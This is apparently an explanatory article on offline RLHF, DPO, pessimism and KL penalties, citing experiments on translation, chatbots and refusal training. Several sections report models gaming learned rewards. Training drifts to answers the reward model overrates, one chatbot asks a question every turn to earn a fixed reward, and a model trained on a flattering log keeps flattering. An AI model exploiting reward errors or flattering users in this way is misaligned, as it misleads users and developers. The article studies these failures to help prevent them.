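ĉ is the slope of a line fitted to the true rewards against the predicted ones. If the true rewards are 0.3 and 0.7 but the model predicts 0.4 and 0.6, ĉ is 2. If the predictions are unrelated to the true rewards, ĉ is near 0 and the objective reduces to reweighted DPM.

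The table compares objectives on the two-row log. Both reward models predict the logged ratings exactly, and both predict a rating of 0.8 for z. The good model predicts 0.05 for w, and the bad one predicts 0.9. All policies answer x1 with y1.

| Answer to x2 | True value | DPM | Reweighted DPM | DC, good reward model | DC, bad reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
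| z | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| w | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.9 |

In their paper on degenerate solutions, Lawrence and colleagues write that DC and ĉDC solve the problem of where the freed probability goes, because the reward model scores every possible output. But in the last column, where the reward model is bad, training picks w, and no rating in the log contradicts that choice.

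### The translation experiment

Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives by adapting translation systems to new kinds of text. They adapted a German-to-English system from parliamentary debates, web pages and news to transcribed TED talks, and a French-to-English system from parliamentary debates to news. For each training sentence in the new domain, they logged the original system's most probable translation. There were about 122,000 such sentences for TED and 30,000 for news.

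The reward was each translation's BLEU score against an existing human translation, not a human rating. The reward model, a random forest that averaged the predictions of ten decision trees, used the same features as the translation system. Its average prediction was within 0.7 points of the average true score in both domains, but its prediction for a single translation was typically off by 15 points on TED and 11 on news.

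The table shows BLEU scores on test sentences. For comparison, Lawrence and colleagues also tuned a system directly on the human translations. The last column comes from a log in which the original system chose its translations at random, so the three methods in that column used the versions of their objectives that include propensities.

| System | TED | News | TED, randomised log |
|---|---|---|---|
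| Original | 22.76 | 25.27 | 22.76 |
| Reweighted DPM | +0.67 | +0.94 | +0.58 |
| DC | +1.41 | +1.05 | +2.04 |
| ĉDC | +2.02 | +1.13 | +2.09 |
| Tuned on human translations | +2.82 | +2.81 | +2.82 |

On TED, ĉDC achieved 72% of the gain from human translations, although it learned only from scores, and it beat DC significantly (p = 0.0017). On news, it achieved 40% of the possible gain and did not beat DC significantly. The two methods were almost the same on news because ĉ never exceeded 1.14 there, while it averaged 1.35 on TED.

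Randomising the log made a significant difference in only one comparison, DC on TED, and even then the result was not significantly better than ĉDC on the deterministic log. Lawrence and colleagues conclude that deterministic logging is acceptable. That seems too broad, given that they tested two tasks and a system with only 12 or 14 adjustable weights.

The same reward model was much less useful for evaluation. On the 10,000 randomised sentences set aside for this, the doubly robust estimate was too high by 8.0 points on TED and 6.6 on news. Using ĉ reduced the errors to 6.1 and 1.0. Self-normalised IPS had been off by 4.0 and 7.8 points, so on TED the reward model made the estimate worse. It also made the estimates vary more between samples, although doubly robust estimation is supposed to reduce variance. Errors in the reward model may matter less in training because training only requires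 finding changes that help, whereas evaluation requires an accurate estimate.

Lawrence and colleagues did not train a system on the reward model's predictions alone, so their experiment does not show how much the correction from the log contributed.

Simulated feedback also avoids most of the difficulties of real ratings. BLEU scores are always the same for the same translation, span the whole scale and are never missing. A real user may misread the source text, give five stars out of politeness or not respond at all. The simulated ratings measured nearly the same thing as the final test, so a system trained on them could gain BLEU points by matching the wording of human translations more closely, without users noticing any improvement. Researchers later ran a much harder test, using ratings from real eBay users.

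### Why optimisation finds overestimated answers

For a large language model, it is impossible to compute the model-based estimate's sum over all outputs. Developers instead sample outputs from the model and average their predicted rewards, as in ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF normally leaves out the correction from the log.

Suppose a model starts by giving y2, z and w equal probability and trains on the bad reward model's predictions of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Its average predicted reward starts at 0.6 and rises towards 0.9 as the probability of w approaches 1. Its average true reward starts at 0.3, rises slightly at first because training also moves probability from y2 to z, and then falls towards 0.

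The error for w matters so much because training searches for the answer with the highest predicted reward. If the reward model had underestimated w instead, training would have avoided w and the error would have done no harm. Among millions of possible answers, some will have predictions that are far too high, and a thorough search will find them. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) connects this to a pattern earlier researchers had observed with learned reward models, in which the true reward first rises during training and then falls.

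Live training tends to correct such errors, so optimism about uncertain answers is useful when a model can explore, as Jaques and colleagues point out. Offline, the same optimism leads the model to favour answers for which it has little or no data.

### Pessimism as a lower bound

Pessimistic methods rank answers by their lowest plausible reward. The developer subtracts a margin from each predicted reward, with a larger margin for answers that have less evidence. Here are the bad reward model's predictions with two invented sets of margins.

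| Answer | Predicted reward | Margin, with evidence about z | Lower bound | Margin, without it | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| z | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| w | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If users have rated many answers that resemble z, its margin is small and the model chooses it, even though w has a higher prediction. If the log contains nothing like z, the model keeps y2. Pessimism avoids the worthless answer w in both cases, but it finds the excellent answer z only when users have rated enough similar answers.

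Zhu and colleagues prove that pessimism can make a large difference even with only four possible answers. They construct a case in which choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are collected. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. A simpler example uses ratings from 0 to 1. Suppose a good answer averages 0.8 over 9,999 ratings, and a worthless answer has a single rating of 1 because the user pressed five stars by mistake. A greedy method picks the worthless answer because its average is higher. A pessimistic method could subtract 1/√m from each average, where m is the number of ratings for that answer. This gives lower bounds of 0.79 for the good answer and 0 for the worthless one, so the method picks the good answer.

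The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and the answer, and that people compare pairs of answers. It fits the weights and then considers every set of weights that is statistically compatible with the comparisons. The margin of uncertainty is large for an answer whose features rarely differed between the compared answers. For example, if both answers in every pair were equally polite, the comparisons don't show how much people value politeness.

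### How much the log has to cover

The guarantee that Zhu and colleagues prove has the form

shortfall ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/p))/n) × coverage,

leaving out a small regularisation term. The shortfall is measured against the best policy, d is the number of features, and p is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage factor measures how well the logged comparisons span the features of the best policy's answers. The log doesn't have to cover bad answers, which is why this condition is much weaker than full support. But it does have to cover good ones. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) proves that no offline algorithm can do without some such condition, using two worlds that produce the same log.

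Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume that the reward is a weighted sum. Their method keeps every reward function that fits the human choices almost as well as the best-fitting one, and picks the policy whose worst-case value across those functions is highest. Worlds A and B from earlier have the same log but differ in whether users like z or w, and we can add a third world in which both answers are worthless. Always answering with y2 is worth 0.5 in all three worlds, while any policy that sometimes answers with z or w is worth less than 0.5 in the third, so the method picks y2.

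Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so Zhan and colleagues measure each policy against a reference, such as the policy that generated one response in each logged pair. They prove that the trained policy does at least as well as this reference with high probability, provided that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also performs nearly as well as any better policy that the log covers. The exact calculation is generally too hard, so they suggest an approximation.

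Longer tasks require more coverage. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at every step the log contains the good actions at least half as often as a good policy would take them. Complete sequences of good actions can still be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times rarer in the log than under that policy. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps is not always enough when people judge only whole sequences. In some cases, the learned policy remains worse than the good one no matter how many comparisons people make. An AI agent's log could therefore contain every good step and still not be enough to learn how to combine them.

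### What a KL penalty guarantees

Calculating a reliable margin for every possible answer of a language model is difficult. The common substitute is a KL penalty, which makes training maximise

average predicted reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is usually the model before training. The best policy for this objective is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(δ̂(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. That factor is 7.4 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

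The table applies the formula to the bad reward model, starting from equal probabilities for y2, z and w.

| β | Probability of w | Predicted average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 49% | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.01 |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but even β = 0.5 makes w more likely than before. The penalty protects better when the original model rarely gave the bad answer. If that model had given w a probability of 1% and split the rest evenly between y2 and z, then β = 0.1 would leave w at 5% and raise the true average to 0.76.

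A KL penalty is therefore a form of pessimism about answers to which the original model gave a low probability. Zhu and colleagues use this to justify the penalty in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. But an answer can be likely and still unrated. If a service always shows its most probable answer, users may never see or rate an answer with a probability of 45%, and the penalty does little to discourage that answer.

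When the original model writes the logged answers by random sampling, the two match better, because likely answers appear often. Kang proves that pessimism is then unnecessary under certain conditions. If a developer fits a reward model to comparisons of such answers, the expected loss from choosing its top-ranked answer shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that under every candidate the best answer beats all others by a fixed minimum margin. Such a margin is plausible for a question with one right answer, but less so for a request for advice, where many good answers are nearly tied. The result also covers only the top-ranked answer, so the randomised policy that users see may still be inaccurate.

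Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that greedy training, which uses the estimated rewards as they are, can lose a constant fraction of the achievable reward when the original model has many rare answers and β is small. A pessimistic method avoids this loss under the same conditions. Ignoring constants, β is small if it is below the largest possible total reward divided by log n, where n is the number of records. With a million records, that threshold is about 7% of the largest possible total reward.

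Liu also proves that a pessimistic method can learn from the original model's samples without a separate coverage assumption, but the proof requires β to be at least 1.4 times the largest possible total reward. In text generation, a penalty that strong lets training at most double the probability of any answer. The amount of data needed also grows with the number of possible situations and actions, which is enormous for a language model.

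A different penalty can be stricter about rare answers. Liu cites 2024 work by Huang and others, who argue that KL regularisation does not prevent over-optimisation and replace it with a penalty based on the χ² divergence. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1. The KL divergence is then only 9.2, because it grows with the logarithm of the change, while the χ² divergence is 9,999.

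### Training a chatbot on people's reactions

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried both a KL penalty and explicit pessimism on real conversations. They built more than 40 chatbots, put them on a website and stored 14,232 exchanges with users. They calculated rewards from features of the text, such as how positive the user's reply sounded, how many words the user typed and how often the user wrote "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions.

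Jaques and colleagues trained new chatbots with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward for each possible next word. Ordinary Q-learning assumes the chatbot will continue with the word that has the highest estimate, so overestimates spread to earlier words. To counter this, they calculated each estimate several times with random parts of the network switched off and used the lowest result. They also added a KL penalty for departing from a chatbot trained on ordinary conversations.

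Without the KL penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Its questions earned a reward that did not depend on how users reacted.

In the 2020 version of the study, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on the larger filtered log and recruited 80 people to talk to them. Participants rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy on seven-point scales, for a total between 5 and 35. The last column combines the rewards calculated from users' behaviour, with higher numbers meaning more positive reactions.

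| Chatbot | Total rating | Reward from users' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Softer form of Q-learning with KL penalty | 11.30 | 0.25 |
| Earlier offline method (BCQ), adapted to text | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning with the lowest of several estimates | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Plain Q-learning | 8.70 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty clearly helped, while taking the lowest estimate made little difference on its own. But people preferred the original chatbot to every version in the table trained with reinforcement learning. The two versions with a KL penalty got more positive reactions but worse ratings than the original, so part of the problem was the choice of rewards. Diversity ratings fell most, from 4.05 to 2.65 for the trained version with the highest total, because the trained chatbots repeated themselves.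 Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log led the chatbots to concentrate on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

Training on a single reward worked better. A chatbot rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored 15.48, close to the original's score. One trained on users' explicit votes scored 14.53, although they voted too rarely to give a strong signal.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

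Pessimism can also make the rewards matter less than one would expect. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents on simulated control tasks, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards: always zero, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On many datasets the agents still performed well. In one task, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, agents trained on wrong rewards often hopped better than the policy that had collected the data.

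Li and colleagues explain this with a small maze that contains a key and pools of lava. A recording stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm assumes the worst about what happens after a recording ends, so it prefers paths where the recording continues. In this maze those paths lead to the key, so the algorithm chooses them even if the rewards are wrong.

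Li and colleagues call this preference for staying within the data a survival instinct. It produces good behaviour only if nearly every way of staying within the data is good, a condition they call positive data bias. If the data contain only safe situations, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will rarely leave them, whatever the rewards. In a preliminary test, they deleted every record that broke a safety rule and trained standard algorithms on the rest. These algorithms performed about as well as the best specialised methods, except on one group of tasks, where the agents often broke the rules.

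The effect disappeared when the data lacked this bias. In another task, a simulated animal runs for 1,000 steps in every recording, so bad runs do not end early. Agents trained there with wrong rewards mostly did no better than copying the data. Agents trained on data from several policies also needed accurate rewards, because the data contained both good and bad ways to continue. More exploration therefore makes a log more informative, but it also makes the trained policy depend more on the ratings.

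Most logs of single answers don't have recordings cut short by a mistake. For the request x2, staying within the data means repeating y2. If an operator filters dangerous answers out of a log, pessimistic training may keep a model away from the ones the filter catches, even when some ratings are wrong. Li and colleagues warn that the bias toward logged behaviour can also conflict with the user's intentions, and then even correct rewards will not produce the right behaviour. A log from a chatbot that flatters everyone contains no examples of honest criticism, so a model that stays close to it will flatter too.

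Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check on offline methods. A developer with a log of human ratings could run this check by shuffling the ratings and retraining. If the new model is just as good as the original, the improvement did not come from how people rated the answers.

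## Training on fixed preference pairs, and what fresh samples add

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common offline method for learning from people's choices between pairs of answers, doesn't require developers to train and check a reward model. A log with one rated answer per request contains no such pairs, so the operator has to show users two answers to choose between or pay people to compare answers.

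With preference pairs, nobody has to decide whether a rating of 0.1 should count for or against an answer, because training always lowers the rejected answer's probability relative to the preferred one's. But a pair still contains no information about the many answers outside it, and even the preferred answer can lose probability to them.

### How DPO turns a choice into a loss

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, started from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, π(y|x) = πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z. Solving for the reward gives

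r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x)/πref(y|x) ] + β log Z.

The more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher its implied reward. Computing Z would require summing over every possible answer, but Z is the same for all answers to one request, so it cancels when we subtract one such answer's reward from another's.

DPO needs only these differences, because it assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

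P(people prefer y⁺ to y⁻) = σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Under this model, people prefer an answer with a reward of 0.8 to one with a reward of 0.1 about 67% of the time. The model assumes that every answer has one reward on a common scale, so it can't represent cycles where people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which someone preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

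−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)] ).

The loss falls whenever the first logarithm grows relative to the second, which can happen even when both fall, as long as the second falls faster.

### How a preferred answer can lose probability

Suppose that someone compared z and y2 as answers to x2 and chose z, and that nobody has seen w. The table shows the loss for several policies, with β = 1.

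| Policy | z | y2 | w | DPO loss | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| z rises | 80% | 8% | 12% | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| z falls | 20% | 2% | 78% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| z almost disappears | 1% | 0.1% | 98.9% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

All three trained policies have the same loss because z is ten times as likely as y2 in each. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the compared answers to a request by the same factor and give the remaining probability to any other answers, and the new policy will also minimise the loss. The policy that RLHF is meant to find minimises the loss, but so do policies that mostly give answers nobody has judged.

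This failure differs from that of IPS and DPM, which raise the probability of low-reward answers because those answers are in the log. DPO lowers the probability of the bad answer, but it can also lower the probability of a good one, and the probability may shift to an answer that nobody rated.

If the model had a separate score for every answer, training on this one pair would always make z more likely, because each update would raise z's score and lower y2's by the same amount. Kim and colleagues saw roughly this when they updated a language model once on a single pair. The preferred answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and most other answers hardly changed. When they instead updated it once on many pairs together, many of the preferred answers became less likely, because making one answer less likely can also make similar answers less likely.

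### Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024) call this fall in the probability of preferred answers likelihood displacement. They found that it can happen even when training on one prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first trained the model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO on one prompt. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs.

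| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

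When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to harmless variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" without a capital letter, but when their meanings were similar, it often went to a token with the opposite meaning.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, and the token's score is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". Tokens whose lists point in that direction get higher scores, whether or not they resemble "No".

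A simplified model shows the effect. Each token has one number for how negative it is: 3 for "Never", 2 for "No" and −2 for "Yes". A token's score is this number multiplied by the model's hidden number. To favour "No" over "Never", training has to lower the hidden number. If it falls by 1, the score of "Never" drops by 3, the score of "No" drops by 2, and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. A model that started with 85% for "No", 10% for "Never" and 5% for "Yes" would end with 23%, 1% and 75%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has grown from 8.5 to 23, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer.

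### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model being trained, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or not. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing.

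The models already refused most of these requests, so for more than 70% of them both answers in the pair were refusals, like "No" and "Never". Training pushed down the refusal that the reward model liked less, and the preferred refusal fell with it. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so a bad tie-breaker did not cause the problem. Each model had also written its own pairs just before training, so the answers were not left over from another model. A developer could run into the same problem by asking people which of two polite refusals they prefer.

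To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. A high score means that training on the pair is likely to pull the preferred answer down. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, which is a large simplification, but the score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the scores in a set, the further its preferred answers fell, and in the sets with the lowest scores the preferred answers became more likely. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer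 into the other did not predict the fall.

Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but beyond that they fell again. This filtering discards at least 85% of the pairs, so with human comparisons, most of the money spent on annotators would be wasted. Computing the scores before anyone judges the pairs would be cheaper, and is possible because swapping the two answers changes the score in a known way.

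### When the fall is useful

Sometimes both answers in a pair should become less likely. Suppose people prefer a 200-word answer to a 300-word one, but would like a 100-word answer best. A model that learns "shorter is better" will move probability from both logged answers to the 100-word one, which is an improvement. If 200 words was already ideal, the same training will make answers too short.

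Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) simulated both outcomes in *The Importance of Online Data*. In one simulation, 100 answers shared 16 features, and the comparisons covered only 50 of the answers. The best answer was not among those 50, yet DPO raised its probability while lowering that of the preferred answers. In another, the model had to learn about each of 500 answers separately, so comparisons within one half gave it no information about the other half. Song and colleagues report that the unseen answers still gained probability on average, although their rewards were random.

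Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often made models better at following general instructions, which suggests that displacement does little harm there. Displacement is riskier in refusal training because the alternative to a refusal is often the answer the developer wants to prevent.

### Changing the loss

One common remedy adds a supervised training term, −log π(y⁺|x), for the preferred answer. In the earlier table this term is 0.22 when z rises to 80% and 1.61 when it falls to 20%, so the two policies no longer have the same loss. Razin and colleagues found that adding the term prevented the drop in refusals, although their data filter raised refusals more. But the term brings back the problem of reinforcing bad answers, because when both answers in a pair are poor, it makes the less poor one more likely.

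Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, instead multiply the rejected answer's logarithm by a number f slightly below 1. With f = 0.75, the losses in the table become 0.14 when z rises, 0.19 when z falls and 0.37 when z almost disappears, so lowering both answers' probabilities now increases the loss. They were responding to pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, such as two near-identical sentences about a man taking a coke from a cooler. They prove that for one update, the change in the preferred answer's probability and the change in the margin between the two answers are both proportional to 1 − f. On most UltraFeedback test pairs, the preferred answer gained probability and the margin shrank. They recommend keeping f close to 1, and report better results than DPO on a chat benchmark.

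*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) compares losses theoretically. Let d be the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−βd)), which keeps falling as d grows. If the log contains one comparison of each pair, as is usual, the loss has no minimum at any finite d, so training keeps pushing d up. IPO, an alternative, uses a squared loss such as (βd − 1)². With β = 0.5, this loss is lowest at d = 2, where the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown by a factor of 7.4. If d rises above 2, training pushes it back down.

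Agarwal and colleagues measure how far the trained policy π is from π\*, the policy that fits people's true preference rates as well as the loss allows. Their bound is

average KL(π\*‖π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + e^R × Cε/(2c),

where ε is the remaining excess loss, C measures how poorly the data cover the answers of π\*, c is the curvature of the loss, and R is the largest size that d can reach. High curvature means that a small error in d noticeably raises the loss. The squared loss has constant curvature, while the logistic loss flattens out as d grows.

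They tested this by training a 770-million-parameter model to summarise posts, with another AI model as the judge. With the logistic loss, quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, quality improved at a similar rate at first and then stayed stable. By the end, d had reached about 73 with the logistic loss and about 5 with the squared loss, and the estimated curvatures were 0.0007 and 2 respectively. Both losses made the preferred and rejected answers less likely, but the drop was much smaller with the squared loss.

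The bound explains the direction of this result better than its size. With R = 73, the factor e^R is about 5 × 10^31, so the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. A squared loss also depends only on d, so it gives the same value to all three trained policies in the earlier table. It removes the incentive to increase d without limit, but does not determine whether z or w ends up with the probability.

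### Fresh samples without new labels

The policies in the table differ in how often they give each answer. When z falls to 20%, most of the model's answers are w, which it used to give only 20% of the time. A developer can detect this shift without knowing whether w is good, by sampling answers and comparing their current probabilities with the original ones. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.36 when z rises, 0.86 when z falls and 1.54 when z almost disappears.

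Song and colleagues' method, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds this divergence to the DPO loss as a penalty and estimates it from answers that the model writes during training. These answers don't need to be rated. DPO alone measures the model's distance from the original only on the logged answers. Song and colleagues prove that DPO therefore needs data covering every possible answer, while RLHF with a bounded reward model can work with less coverage.

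In their summarisation tests, GPT-4 judged the results:

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO still had a lower win rate than ordinary RLHF with PPO. This is unsurprising, because the penalty only discourages unfamiliar answers, regardless of their quality.

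### The same comparisons, with and without fresh samples

Ordinary RLHF uses a model of people's preferences to judge the fresh samples. It isn't obvious that this helps, because the preference model learns from the same comparisons that DPO would use directly. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a controlled experiment. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, labelled pairs of answers from four public datasets. The offline method trained on those pairs. The online method used them to train a smaller preference model, which then labelled new pairs that the language model generated during training. Both methods used the squared IPO loss, so the only difference in training was the source of the pairs.

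At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online method generally won more often against a fixed opponent, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Both methods eventually got worse with further training.

To find the cause, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a model offline on the result. This model had the same data as the online one but still did much worse, except on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A little shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers don't have to come from the exact current version of the model, only from one close to it. When both answers in every pair came from the final online model, offline training improved the starting model only slightly, even though those answers were better. It worked better on pairs in which at least one answer came from the starting model.

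The offline models picked the preferred answer in 60–70% of the logged pairs, while the online models did no better than chance but wrote better answers. A model can learn to rank two logged answers correctly while giving both a tiny probability, and the ranking then has little effect on what it writes. With fresh samples, training compares answers that the model is currently likely to give.

The gap narrowed only slowly as model size increased, in tests of models with up to 11 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards, and the simulated ratings had none of the inconsistency or misreading found in human ratings.

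### How often the samples need refreshing

Lanchantin and colleagues tested settings between the two extremes, using Llama 3.1 8B. An automatic checker labelled the mathematics pairs, and a reward model labelled the chat pairs. GPT-4o judged the results in the last two columns.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
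| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | Not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing the samples every 100 updates gave the full benefit. On chat, training with an interval of 100 was unstable at the settings tested, and an interval of 10 recovered less than half of the gap on ArenaHard. In the mathematics runs with refreshed samples, the preferred answers did not lose much probability, and adding a supervised term made no difference.

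Fresh samples did not correct the reward model, which gave longer answers higher scores, so the chat models wrote longer and longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore had to account for length when choosing which version to keep. Online training on chat alone also lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, show that with a suitable loss the interval can be much longer. Their method, OAPL, samples a group of answers from a frozen copy of the model, π_old, and gives every answer its own target:

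β log[ π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) ] = r(x, y) − V, where V = β log( average of exp(r/β) over the group ).

Training minimises the squared distance from these targets. With β = 1 and four equally likely answers, one correct (r = 1) and three wrong (r = 0), V is 0.36, so the correct answer should become 1.9 times as likely and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely. These factors leave the total probability unchanged. DPO fixes only the ratio between two answers' probabilities, whereas OAPL also fixes the probabilities themselves, so a model that made the correct answer less likely would miss its target.

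On competition mathematics, OAPL refreshed its samples every 50 updates and beat a version of GRPO whose samples were at most one update old. It also trained stably when the samples were refreshed every 100 updates. For programming, Ritter and colleagues used two offline rounds. In the first, they sampled eight answers per problem, dropped the problems with no correct answer, and trained for about 400 updates. In the second, they sampled again on 4,000 problems and trained on those answers. The best of four saved versions matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which was trained with GRPO from the same starting point. OAPL used about 200,000 generated answers, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder.

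So training need not be on-policy to match on-policy results. But OAPL's training data was still very different from a user log, because a program checked every answer, the samples came from the model that each round started with, and each problem had several answers. With one answer per request, V equals that answer's reward and the target is zero, so OAPL would train the model to keep the answer's probability unchanged. Dropping problems without a correct answer would also exclude every request like x2, whose only logged answer is bad.

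### What only fresh human feedback can add

None of these experiments collected new human judgements during training, so they don't show how much new human feedback would have added. Fresh samples helped because they let the developer get more out of the existing labels, or because a program could produce correct new labels.

Tang and colleagues give a reason to expect fresh human comparisons to help. Their smaller preference model became less accurate as the language model's answers moved away from those in the original pairs, so its labels were least reliable for the newest kinds of answer. If a preference model wrongly ranks w above z, one round of human comparisons between the two would expose the mistake, and the preference model could learn from it.

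### Training in repeated batches

Repeated batches supply fresh human feedback without letting it change a live model directly. A cycle can work as follows:

1. Deploy a fixed model and collect people's reactions or comparisons.
2. Close the batch, filter it, and train a candidate offline, drawing fresh samples from the candidate if the method needs them.
3. Test the candidate, and have people judge some of its new answers.
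4. Release it to a small share of users, then to everyone, and start the next batch.

Kim and colleagues describe the training part of such a cycle for DPO. After each round, the new model becomes the reference model, and a new dataset replaces the old one. Tang and colleagues say that an offline algorithm with repeatedly updated data is effectively an online algorithm. That is right in terms of learning, but the cycle differs in safety because it includes a test between training and release.

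The test matters because the DPO loss can fall while the model gets much worse. In the example with x2, the developer would see the loss drop from 0.69 to 0.10 even if most of the probability had moved to w. Tracking the probability of preferred answers would show that z had become less likely, and reading some new answers from the model would reveal w. Razin and colleagues' models refused less often on requests they had been trained on, so counting refusals before release would have caught the failure.

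Resetting the reference model each round also loosens the KL penalty over time. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, a response's probability can rise to at most 7.4 times its reference probability in one round, but to about 400 times its original probability after three. A developer who relies on the penalty for safety should therefore measure the distance from an older, well-tested model too.

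The protection the cycle offers depends on its length. The table compares cycles of three months, one week and five hours. Five hours is the shortest interval that Cursor reports for its coding agent.

| | Three months | One week | Five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | 4 | 52 | About 1,750 |
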